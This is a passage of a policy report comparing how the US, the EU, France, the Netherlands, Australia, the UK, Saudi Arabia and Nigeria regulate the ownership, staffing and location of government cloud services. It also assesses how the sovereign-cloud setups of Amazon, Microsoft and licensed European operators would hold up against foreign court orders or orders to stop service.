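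The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version its armed services committee sent to the full chamber in June, has the most provisions that bear on data centres. It would ban the Pentagon's use of Chinese-made optical fibre, which carries data between servers and buildings, and the acquisition of modems or routers that involve companies under Chinese ownership or control. Other sections call for an audit of cellular modules in the Pentagon's systems and amend the rules on printed circuit boards. One would consolidate and rationalise the existing restrictions on buying from certain countries, which suggests that at least some senators find them hard to follow.

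In June 2026, Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, proposed rules that go beyond hardware to cover the companies that run a service. Starting June 30, 2028, his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from buying products or services that handle the personal records or health information of its staff, troops or their families if they store or process that data in a covered foreign country. It would also bar those that rely on operating software, network connections or storage administered by a company domiciled in such a country.

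Under the amendment, for example, the Pentagon could not buy a payroll service if a company domiciled in a covered country managed its storage from there, even if all the servers were in Virginia and no data ever left the state. The test would be the administering company's domicile, so the amendment would not by itself exclude a citizen of that country who worked in Dublin for an American provider.

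The contractor would also have to notify the Pentagon promptly if any supplier "at any tier" became subject to the ban. A payroll company may know who runs its storage but is unlikely to know who administers the network of its supplier's supplier. The House never votes on many of the amendments its members submit to the defence bill, and there is no clear sign that it adopted this one.

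## What do Europe and other governments require of a cloud's owners and staff?

Whether Lin, the Chinese citizen who works in Ireland for an American cloud provider, meets the Pentagon's staffing rules depends on her legal status. France's main cloud scheme has no nationality test for her, but it would reject her employer because it is American. European officials worry less about spying by engineers than about a court order or sanctions notice sent to the provider's head office, which even loyal staff in Europe might have to obey.

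### What the US CLOUD Act allows

Much of that worry concerns the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's e-mails, and Microsoft refused to hand over the ones it stored in Dublin. The case reached the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the Act before the justices ruled. Providers under US jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it, as Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* explains.

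A rule that data must stay in Europe therefore doesn't prevent American courts from ordering a company to hand it over. If a parent company in Seattle can tell its Irish subsidiary to copy a file, a prosecutor can argue that the parent controls the file.

The Act has limits that European critics sometimes leave out. Officials must still follow the legal process that US law already requires, normally a judge's warrant for the contents of messages, and the provider can challenge the demand. The Act includes a special procedure for objecting that disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider can still ask the court to weigh the conflict between the laws.

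The Act also doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they hold. If only the customer has the keys, the provider may have only encrypted files to hand over. Biometric Update points out that the provider could still disclose other information it holds, and that the customer still depends on the provider to keep the service running.

The provider may also face conflicting laws. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has said that a foreign authority's demand is not in itself sufficient legal grounds for transferring personal data. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

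A European-owned cloud provider can still come under American jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. Other countries also demand data stored abroad. In 2025, a Canadian court upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French provider with a Canadian subsidiary, to produce customer information from servers outside Canada.

Europeans also fear losing the service altogether. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe's critical systems run on other people's technology and that "someone else can switch it off", according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Sanctions or export controls could force an American provider to cut off a European government, even one that had encrypted every file. The CLOUD Act gives nobody the power to switch off a service.

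### France's SecNumCloud

France's SecNumCloud scheme has the most detailed ownership rules. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets the requirements, and providers apply to have particular services qualified. A 2024 law requires state bodies that put especially sensitive data on a commercial cloud to choose one that protects it from access by non-EU authorities. In practice, this steers them towards SecNumCloud-qualified services.

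Under ANSSI's current requirements, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), a cloud provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must all be in an EU country. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%.

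An American company with a 30% stake would therefore disqualify a provider even if French investors held the other 70%. Two American companies with 20% each would also disqualify it, because their combined 40% is over the limit. Non-EU shareholders also can't have a contractual veto or the right to appoint most of the board, which prevents a provider from giving a small shareholder large powers.

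These limits make it hard for a foreign owner to order the provider's staff to copy a file. They offer less protection against a foreign court that has jurisdiction over the provider itself, as in the OVHcloud case. ANSSI partly addresses this by requiring the provider to list the remaining risks from non-EU laws designed to collect customers' data without their consent, and to give customers its assessment of their exposure to foreign law if they ask.

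Separate rules cover suppliers that are based outside the EU or controlled from outside it. These suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, including technical data such as administrators' identities, access settings and logs. The provider must also be able to keep its service running without such a supplier, using either its own skills or services available from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified under SecNumCloud.

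### Who may run a SecNumCloud service

SecNumCloud restricts where staff work but sets no nationality test for them. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, and staff must administer and monitor the service from there. If Lin moved to a French-owned provider, she could administer its service from Dublin as long as she passed the provider's checks.

The provider carries out those checks itself, as far as employment law allows, and must make them more thorough when the customer's information is more sensitive. ANSSI requires stronger checks for administrators who can raise their own permissions, act without leaving a trace or turn off the logs. Under the Pentagon's January 2025 rules, the deepest investigations at IL5 were for people who could read customer data. The French rule is based on whether people could hide their actions, so it covers potential saboteurs as well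 as thieves.

ANSSI allows some support from outside the EU. The provider must document which tasks staff abroad may do for customers and how it controls and supervises their access from within the EU. Its contract must name the support's location. Meera, the programmer in Bangalore, could help a French customer with a fault but couldn't administer the service from there. This resembles Microsoft's escort arrangement and could have the same weakness, since ANSSI doesn't require the supervisor to understand the system. Unlike in Microsoft's arrangement, however, the customer knows about the foreign support before signing.

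A qualification lasts three years, as in one decision by ANSSI (2025), and requires at least one audit a year by a qualified auditor. ANSSI warns that the scheme offers only contractual commitments, not a strong technical guarantee, that the provider won't look at the data. It advises customers who want technical protection to encrypt the data under their own control.

### The dispute over a European certificate

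France wanted similar rules across the EU. Under a 2019 law, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began designing a certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS, so that a provider could prove its security once rather than separately in each country. ENISA published its first draft in December 2020.

France and some other countries then pushed for the highest level to require protection from non-EU law. A 2023 draft would have limited that level to companies headquartered in the EU and free from non-EU control. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries resisted, partly because their governments and companies relied on American services. When a March 2024 draft dropped the ownership requirements, 18 European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, objected that this would expose Europeans' most sensitive data to foreign law.

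The EU still has not adopted the EUCS certification scheme. Under the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), certification would cover technical security and a new law would cover foreign control. This separation is sensible because a service can have excellent defences against hackers and still have to obey a foreign court. Work on EUCS would then resume.

### The Commission's own scoring system

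The Commission had already tried out a way to measure foreign control, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it published in October 2025 for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. A cloud is "sovereign" here if a chosen country or bloc, and no foreign power, controls its data and operation.

The framework has five levels. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, lists the lower four as no sovereignty (level 0), jurisdictional sovereignty (1), data sovereignty (2) and digital resilience (3). Level 4 is full digital sovereignty. The Commission assesses a service in eight areas, requires a minimum level in each, and then calculates an overall score. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score and legal exposure for 10%.

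A bidder that meets the minimum levels can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. For example, a better record on staffing and operations could offset some dependence on foreign software. SecNumCloud doesn't allow such trade-offs, so a provider with a 30% American shareholder fails however good its operations are. In April 2026, the Commission awarded contracts under its tender worth up to €180 million over six years.

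### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. By the Commission's figures, three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, traces some of the proposal's ideas to SecNumCloud.

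The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels". The table summarises the main criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). All four generally require providers to keep data in the EU.

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Technical support | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | No citizenship test | Allowed from outside the EU, with safeguards | No general restriction |
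| 2 | Allowed if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | Located in the EU; citizens available if the customer needs them | Only from within the EU | Allowed, with audits of security-relevant code and a plan for replacing it |
| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission has recognised the foreign country | EU citizens located in the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents | Same as level 2 |
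| 4 | Barred | EU citizens located in the EU | Same as level 3 | Barred if a foreign country or company effectively controls its development |

A provider could assess itself for level 1. It would need an independent audit for the higher levels, followed by a review every year.

The proposal has no equivalent of France's 24% and 39% ceilings. Auditors would examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, as well as vetoes, loans and long-term commercial ties. The 5% figure only determines which owners they examine. A foreign company could hold more than that without controlling the provider, or control it through a loan while owning no shares. This test is harder to evade than a percentage limit, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgement, and two auditors might disagree about the same company.

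The citizenship rule at levels 3 and 4 brings European policy closer to the Pentagon's. Lin could not work on a level 3 service, but could work on a level 2 service unless the customer asked for citizens. The Commission would be stricter about permanent residents than the Pentagon, which accepts them below IL6. Staff who handle classified information would also need a national security clearance where appropriate.

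The rule doesn't clearly cover programmers. The Commission defines personnel as people who support the service's "delivery, administration, security, availability, or operation". In its guidance on citizenship, it mentions people with access to the system, customer support staff and those with management control of the company. Programmers who write code but never log in to the system could fall outside the rule, as such programmers do in the United States.

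At level 4, however, the proposal restricts software in a way that American rules do not. The provider would have to show that no foreign country or company has effective control over a component's design, development or maintenance. Auditors would also ask who developed the software and in which country. Because the test is about control, a European company might still be able to employ Meera to write a level 4 component in Bangalore, but it could not buy the same component from her American employer.

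These criteria don't cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run on American processors or on servers with Chinese memory. The American approach is almost the opposite and concentrates on hardware. The EU plans to address hardware in a separate revision of its Cybersecurity Act. A proposal published by the Council of the European Union would reduce reliance on "high-risk suppliers" established in, or controlled from, countries that raise cybersecurity concerns.

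### Which services would need which level

National governments would have a year after the law takes effect to assess their public services, and would reassess them every two years. They would identify activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice and energy, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would need only level 1. If an assessment required a switch to another cloud, the European Commission would allow up to 12 months for the move.

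Mondaq's legal analysis *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that the Commission expects only 1% of public services to need level 4, which has the strictest rules. Level 3 could affect many more contracts.

A buyer could also seek an exemption to use an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* predicts that the cost exemption will let some organisations stay with American providers. That seems plausible, because moving a large system is expensive and the drawbacks of staying are much harder to measure.

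American companies could also qualify at some levels. Level 1 does not ban foreign control, so the headline claim in Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), that no US provider can legally meet the framework's standards, is too broad. Level 2 is less certain, because an American-owned provider would have to show that it had prevented access by the US government, and an auditor might doubt that it could.

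For level 3, the Commission would first have to recognise the United States as a suitable country. To qualify, a country would need privacy protection that the EU considers adequate, an open cloud market and no laws that let it force a provider to disrupt its service or hand over data in ways that conflict with EU rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

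Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives the view of CCIA, a technology trade association, that it discriminates against foreign companies. Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, expect it to preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a sovereignty problem but regulates it as an information security problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds support among several European groups and objections mostly from outside the EU.

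### What Parliament and the member states want to change

The text could change a lot before it becomes law. In November 2026, the two lead negotiators in the European Parliament, van Lanschot and Diego Solier of Spain, published a draft report. They warned that the Commission's version could allow "label shopping", in which a provider looks for the country that will approve it most easily.

Their main remedy is a common list of the level each activity needs. techUK, a British trade association, reports in *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* that tax records, social security and critical health information would need level 3, and classified information, defence and intelligence would need level 4. A government could depart from the list only by notifying the Commission and documenting its reasons. The two negotiators would also extend the rules to critical activities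 of private companies in sectors such as energy, and cut the time for moving to another cloud to six months.

However, they would relax the staffing rule by letting EU residents do work that the Commission reserves for citizens. This would probably open level 3 to Lin if she worked for a qualifying provider, and would bring the rule closer to the U.S.-person test.

The draft from the Council, which represents the member states, instead removes defence and national security from the law entirely, techUK reports. If that version is adopted, the law will not cover many of the most obvious candidates for level 4, and each country will continue to set its own rules for them.

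Ireland chairs the Council until the end of December and aims to submit a progress report by then, according to *The EU's proposed CADA*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Mondaq analysis gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. Most of the law would apply a year after it enters into force, so providers would be unlikely to face the new requirements before late 2028.

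### The American objection

The US government is trying to keep these rules from spreading. On November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled American diplomats to tell them to defend the CLOUD Act (Satter, 2026, *Rubio weist US-Diplomaten zur Verteidigung von Datengesetz an*, Reuters). He complained that governments increasingly cite the Act to justify policies that disadvantage or exclude American providers. He named SecNumCloud and the proposed EU law as examples and pointed to debates in Malaysia as a sign that the concern was spreading beyond Europe. Diplomats have until December 19 to raise the matter with their host governments.

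The cable instructed them to cite the Justice Department's oversight and the possibility of court review, and to reject comparisons with China. According to Rubio, Chinese law makes companies hand over data without due process or an effective right to object.

An earlier cable, dated February 18, attacked data sovereignty laws more generally. It warned that they would disrupt data flows, raise costs and cybersecurity risks, and limit AI and cloud services, according to *US Orders Diplomats to Fight Data Sovereignty Initiatives* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board that regulates the Dutch intelligence services, thought the more aggressive U.S. approach might be a response to Europe's growing wariness of American technology companies.

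In response to the November cable, the Commission said its proposal strikes the right balance between technological sovereignty and openness to like-minded partners. French government sources told Reuters that SecNumCloud is meant to guarantee that nobody can seize European cloud data outside a European legal framework.

Rubio has a good point about the limits of the Act, since a warrant that a judge has approved and a company can contest is very different from an order that no one can challenge. But this doesn't fully answer the European objection that the judge is American and applies American law. The US government reasons in much the same way when it reviews a defence contractor's foreign ownership, because it takes a foreign owner's power to interfere into account even if the owner hasn't used it.

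### Why the Dutch government blocked Kyndryl

The Netherlands applied this reasoning to the sale of an existing supplier. Kyndryl, an American technology company, agreed to buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company, for about €100 million. Solvinity supports the infrastructure for DigiD, which residents use to log in to government services such as tax and healthcare, and for MijnOverheid, the government's portal for official messages and personal records.

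The Dutch government prohibited the purchase on national security grounds. After an administrative review, it reaffirmed its decision on October 13, 2026, according to a filing Kyndryl made with American regulators the next month. Legal proceedings continue.

Biometric Update found no public evidence that American authorities had sought DigiD data or that either company had mishandled government data. DigiD doesn't store medical or financial records, but it handles logins to government services, so its operator could learn a good deal about people's dealings with the state. A shutdown would lock millions of people out of those services.

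After the sale, the same Dutch staff could have kept running the same servers in the same building. The deal would then have broken no rules on nationality, vetting or location, so only an ownership test could have stopped it.

Blocking the sale does not settle who will run DigiD in the long term. Solvinity's contract runs through August 2028 to give the government time to prepare a transition. The government will then award the next contract under its defence and security purchasing law, which gives it more freedom to consider national security. Similarly, Switzerland's justice minister, Beat Jans, reportedly blocked plans in February to use Amazon for part of the country's electronic identity system, the infrastructure that checks whether a digital identity is valid.

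### Australia plans for a change of owner

Australia had a comparable problem several years earlier. Its defence department kept data at a Sydney data centre owned by Global Switch, a British company. In 2016, Chinese investors agreed to buy 49% of the parent company. The department later decided to move its data out, which was expensive and took years.

Australia then created a Hosting Certification Framework, which covers the ownership and supply chains of the data centres and cloud services that hold its sensitive data. At the "Assured" level, a provider accepts safeguards against a change of ownership or control, such as financial penalties that help pay for moving the government's data. At the higher "Strategic" level, the government can also set conditions on who owns and controls the provider.

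American-owned providers can reach Australia's top level, as Amazon and Microsoft have. The Australian government mainly wants to know who controls a provider and to have a remedy if control changes. Its staffing rules are stricter because security clearances normally require Australian citizenship, though officials can waive this.

### Britain relies on vetting

The British government has no general requirement that its cloud providers be British or that their staff be British citizens. It puts more weight on checking individuals.

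The lowest step is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, an employment check covering identity, the right to work, recent jobs and unspent criminal convictions. The main levels of national security vetting come next, starting with the Counter-Terrorist Check, which is for people whose work could help a terrorist reach a target. Security Check clearance allows regular, unsupervised access to Secret information and includes a review of the person's finances. Developed Vetting is for regular access to Top Secret information and adds a detailed interview about the person's private life.

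Officials normally expect an applicant to have lived in Britain for three years for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because investigators need records they can examine. An Indian engineer who has lived in Leeds for six years could therefore receive a Security Check and maintain a system holding Secret data, unless the job was reserved for British nationals. The same engineer would have to become a US citizen to qualify for an American IL6 system. A British citizen who has just returned from ten years in Dubai might still have trouble getting British clearance.

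### Saudi staff and Nigerian data centres

Saudi Arabia reserves some jobs for its citizens. The National Cybersecurity Authority's 2020 cloud controls require a provider to fill the cybersecurity posts in its Saudi data centres with qualified Saudi nationals. The authority's 2019 controls for critical systems do the same for technical support and development. The 2019 rule is unusual because it covers people who build systems as well as those who run them.

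Such a rule can both reduce foreign governments' influence over the staff and create skilled jobs in a country that sets quotas for employing its own citizens in many industries. It is hard to tell how much of the rule is about security, because a government that cared only about employment might write almost the same rule.

Nigeria has focused on where data is stored. Under local-content guidelines first issued in 2013, companies must host government data inside the country unless officials approve an exception. Further guidelines take effect in January 2027. As in South Africa, a storage rule alone still lets people abroad administer the systems, so it supports the local data-centre industry more reliably than it keeps foreign administrators out.

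### Which tests each system uses

The table compares the five tests. A dash means the rules described here contain no general test of that kind, though a particular contract or another law might.

| System | Nationality | Vetting | Location | Ownership | Origin of parts and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, IL4 to IL6 | U.S. persons; citizens at IL6 | Government background investigation | Data under US jurisdiction | Foreign ownership review at IL6 | Bans on named companies and certain chips |
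| France, SecNumCloud | — | Provider's own checks, stricter for powerful administrators | Data and administration in the EU | Non-EU limits of 24% each and 39% in total | Foreign suppliers allowed, but kept away from data |
| Proposed EU law, levels 3 and 4 | EU citizens | Clearance for classified information where appropriate | Data, staff and support in the EU | No foreign control, with possible exceptions at level 3 | Software only; strictest at level 4 |
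| United Kingdom | Some reserved posts | Several levels, with expected periods of residence | — | — | — |
| Australia | Citizenship normally needed for a clearance | Clearance for some jobs | — | Conditions on control and changes of owner | Review of supply-chain risks |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi nationals in certain jobs | Checks on staff with access | — | — | — |
| Nigeria, 2013 guidelines | — | — | Government data in Nigeria | — | — |

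## Can a cloud built by a foreign company be run independently of it?

European buyers increasingly worry about depending on American technology, though most still use it. In a survey by the German trade association Bitkom, 73% of companies said they were worried, up from 38% in 2024, according to PCtipp's *Microsoft erweitert sein Angebot für digitale Souveränität*. To keep these customers, American providers now offer several ways to separate a service from the company that built it.

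Amazon has set up a German subsidiary with its own staff and data centres. Microsoft runs its European service itself, but people in Europe supervise its engineers' remote access. Google and Microsoft also license their technology to European companies, which run it in separate data centres.

Suppose a European tax office keeps its records in each kind of cloud. Four things could go wrong:

- An American court orders the builder to hand over the records.
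- The US government orders American companies to stop serving the tax office.
- Someone hides malicious code in a software update.
- The builder stops sending updates.

The table gives the likely results.

| Event | Local subsidiary (Amazon) | Supervised access (Microsoft) | Licensed operator (S3NS, Bleu, Delos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order for data | The American parent may have to comply, but encryption can limit what it can produce | Same | The builder has no routine access, and the operator is a European company |
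| Order to stop service | Local staff could carry on, unless the owner overrules them | Microsoft would have to stop, or hand over to a partner | The operator could carry on |
| Malicious update | Local staff could hold it back if they noticed it | Microsoft would install it | The operator could hold it back if its staff noticed it |
| Halt to updates | Local developers have a copy of the source code | The service depends on Microsoft | The service runs on, but becomes less secure |

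### Amazon's German subsidiary

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on January 15, 2026. It launched with 90 of AWS's 240 services, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. It is a separate "partition" of AWS, like the company's GovCloud for American agencies. AWS says that a login for one partition doesn't work in another and that customers can't use its automatic copying tools between them. Billing data and the records of each customer's users and permissions stay in the EU.

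AWS's current staffing rule, set out in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, allows only EU residents located in the EU to control day-to-day operations, including data centre access, technical support and customer service. AWS is "gradually transitioning" to EU citizens located in the EU and has added citizenship to its hiring requirements, but gives no completion date. Lin, the Chinese citizen who lives in Ireland, would qualify now but not after the transition. A French citizen living in Boston would not qualify under either rule.

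AWS says it wants all operators to have "enduring ties to the EU", and that EU institutions use a similar rule in their own hiring. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had also asked for staff who were all EU citizens. AWS's rule covers the people who operate the cloud but not everyone who writes its software, so a programmer like Meera could still work on the code in Bangalore.

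The service is set up as four German companies, a parent and three subsidiaries that employ the operators, own the infrastructure and hold the digital certificates. Both managing directors are EU citizens, although one, Stefan Hoechbauer, also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. The advisory board's five members are all EU citizens living in the EU. Three of them work for Amazon, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews.

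Mustafa Isik, an AWS technologist, describes the result as "zero operational control" outside the EU (Isik (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*). But Amazon still owns the German companies, and under German law the owner of a limited company can normally give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them. The directors may refuse an unlawful instruction, but not one they merely consider unwise. AWS says the directors and the advisory board must act in the interest of the European cloud, but this duty would help in a dispute with Amazon only if Amazon could not replace them. EU customers sign their contracts with AWS's existing Luxembourg company, not with the German companies. The Luxembourg company also serves customers of AWS's ordinary European data centres.

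Other American companies are copying the model. In November 2026, Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, said it would set up an Irish company to run its European service. The new company's board will consist of EU citizens, but they will be Workday executives, according to *Workday to spin up new EU entity to safeguard Sovereign Cloud service* (Shepherd, 2026).

### Microsoft's supervised access

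Microsoft took a different approach in June 2025 with a system called Data Guardian. In *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, the company promised that only its staff living in Europe would control remote access to systems holding European customers' data. If an engineer in Seattle needed to log in, someone in Europe would have to approve the session and watch it in real time, and a tamper-evident log would record it.

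This version had a gap because the supervisors worked for Microsoft. If head office wanted an engineer to copy a file, it could instruct both the engineer and the supervisor.

On October 20, 2026, Microsoft announced that a "trusted European partner" would do the supervising (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). Microsoft can't give orders to the partner's staff as it can to its own, though it can presumably end the contract. A new log, the Production Touch Ledger, also records what engineers do during a session.

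The coverage seems to have narrowed, however. In 2025, Microsoft promised supervision of "all remote access". The 2026 version applies to "qualifying" access to "in-scope" systems in the EU and four neighbouring countries, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight*. *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Frontier, adds that Microsoft is introducing the supervision in stages. The tax office would need to ask which of its services are in scope, and since when.

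It should also ask whether the supervisors know enough to check the work. In the American escort system, many supervisors couldn't judge the commands they were supposed to check, and basing supervisors in Europe doesn't solve that problem.

For customers who want more separation, Microsoft sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre. The customer's staff operate it, and they can do so without any connection to Microsoft. A feature added in October, still in public preview, lets a customer switch a running system from connected to disconnected. The tax office could use the normal connection most of the time and cut it in a crisis, if it already had the hardware and people who knew how to run it.

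### European and Chinese companies with a licence

Under the third arrangement, a local company operates the cloud and the American company supplies the technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's software. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft's software for the German public sector. Google and Thales have announced a similar service for Germany.

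ANSSI gave S3NS its SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. The software is American, but the scheme allows this if the foreign supplier can't reach customers' data. Google's engineers can write code for S3NS but have no accounts on its live systems. If S3NS needs Google's help with a fault, S3NS staff have to describe the problem or supervise the repair.

China has used licensed operators for longer. Its law prevents foreign companies from running public clouds there on their own. The Chinese company 21Vianet has operated Microsoft's Azure in China since 2014, and Microsoft describes the service as physically separate from its global cloud. Two other Chinese companies operate AWS's regions, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. In 2017, Sinnet agreed to buy the Beijing hardware from Amazon for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), while Amazon kept the rights to its technology.

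These operators protect customers from the American government but not from the Chinese government, which has direct power over the operators. The European versions have the same limit. S3NS, for example, must obey French courts. This is no drawback for a French tax office, but a Polish or Brazilian customer might consider it one.

Licensed clouds have sometimes disappointed their customers. Microsoft tried one in Germany in the 2010s, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as trustee controlling access to customers' data, even for Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and later closed the service. Computer Weekly's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* attributes the failure of such early efforts largely to their limited range of services. A licensed cloud tends to lag behind the original because each new service has to work without the builder's global systems, and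 the operator's staff have to learn to run it.

### A court order for the tax records

Under the CLOUD Act, an American court could decide that Amazon controls the records its German subsidiaries hold, and order the company to produce them. A court could more easily find that Microsoft controls the records in its service, because Microsoft runs the service itself.

AWS replies that, since it began counting in 2020, it has disclosed to the US government no content that government or business customers stored outside the United States. This is useful evidence that such disclosures are rare, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen in a serious political conflict, when a government might try powers it rarely uses.

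Both companies put more weight on encryption. What this achieves depends on who holds the keys, and the tax office has three main choices:

- It can let the provider create and manage the keys. This takes the least work but gives the least protection.
- It can control keys stored in the provider's hardware. AWS says that its staff have no technical means of extracting such keys.
- It can keep the main key in its own hardware, or with a company it trusts. Microsoft made a new version of this option generally available in October 2026 for supported services. AWS also supports external keys.

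With an external key, the cloud can unlock the data only by sending a request to the tax office's device. If the tax office switches the device off, the stored records become unreadable, except for any data the cloud has already unlocked. The tax office also takes on a new risk, because losing the key means losing the records.

External keys protect stored files well, but the cloud still has to decrypt a record to calculate someone's tax. AWS tries to protect the decrypted data with Nitro, hardware and software that keep its employees out of a customer's running machine. NCC Group, a security company that AWS hired, reviewed the design and found no mechanism for AWS staff to read customers' content on those machines. Microsoft sells "confidential" virtual machines for a similar purpose.

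These protections have exceptions, as AWS says only that "many" of its core services give operators no access. The protections also depend on code that AWS, an American company, writes. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such an order can go. An order to weaken Nitro would face strong legal objections, but when data is encrypted, access to it depends on what software the provider can be forced to write.

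A licensed operator is better protected against orders to disclose data. Google has no routine access to records held by S3NS, so an order to Google would probably produce nothing. An American court could still order S3NS to hand over data if S3NS did enough business in the United States. The tax office can reduce the remaining risk by holding its own encryption key, as it can with Amazon or Microsoft.

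Roger Halbheer, a security officer at Microsoft, argues in Help Net Security's *Sovereignty vs. security* (2026) that Europeans are asking for the impossible, because governments can compel providers almost everywhere, including in Europe. He is right about those powers, but the tax office is already subject to its own government's courts. A foreign court adds a second authority, one that the country's voters can't influence.

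### An order to stop serving the customer

Sanctions have already disrupted access to American software. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. The Associated Press later reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account. Microsoft said it never stopped providing services to the court itself. European sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

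Amazon's German subsidiary might be able to keep serving a customer that the US government had ordered Amazon to cut off. Most US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches, but not companies they incorporate abroad. An order can cover those foreign companies too, as the sanctions on Iran and Cuba do. Even under a narrower order, Amazon in Seattle generally could not help the subsidiary serve the customer. The subsidiary would need to run the cloud alone, and its managing directors might have to resist their owner.

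At the launch, journalists asked AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, whether the United States could shut the cloud down in a conflict. He declined to discuss hypothetical questions, Computer Weekly reports. Michael Hanisch, head of technology at AWS in Germany, told Reuters that the service could continue even if the United States banned software exports or the EU lost its internet connection to the rest of the world, according to ExtraDienst's *Amazon startet Extra-Cloud für Europa*.

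AWS tested part of this claim on October 24, 2026. The European cloud normally connects to the company's global systems through AWS's private worldwide network and through a system that lets the European team transfer a limited amount of operational data, according to *AWS* (2026) in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The team switched off both links for several hours and sent traffic over the public internet instead. AWS reported that customers' applications kept working and that users could still reach their data.

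The exercise is good evidence that the cloud doesn't need a constant connection to Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. But Amazon ran it, on a Saturday of its own choosing, and left the public internet connected. It lasted only a few hours, which is too short for certificates to expire, spare parts to run out or a serious new flaw to appear. It also couldn't test what the directors would do if Amazon ordered them to stop.

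An independent test would be stronger evidence. At the launch, BSI president Claudia Plattner said of operation without any connection to the United States, "We have to test this now." The BSI does not appear to have published a result. In *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch*, the technology analysis firm CCS Insight sees some value in AWS's definite promises, because outsiders can challenge them.

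Microsoft's supervised service is the most exposed to a stop order. Supervisors can refuse an engineer's login, but they don't run the service, so it would stop if Microsoft had to withdraw. Microsoft has promised to fight such an order in court, and TechRadar's *'Trust cannot be claimed. It needs to be earned through our actions'* (2026) reports that this "Digital Resilience Commitment" is now binding in the company's government contracts.

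If Microsoft loses in court, it plans to rely on European partners. It says it will keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them. It also has an agreement with Delos to keep services running in a crisis. The partners would have to take over a service they had not been running, possibly within days, for far more customers than they have now. They might manage this for a few ministries, but are unlikely to manage it for every Microsoft customer in Europe.

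S3NS, Bleu and Delos could keep operating at first if their contracts with Google or Microsoft ended, because they already run their own services and the software would still be on their machines. The software could stop working only if it depended on a licence check or a signal from the builder. A government can test for that in advance by disconnecting the software from the builder.

### A malicious update

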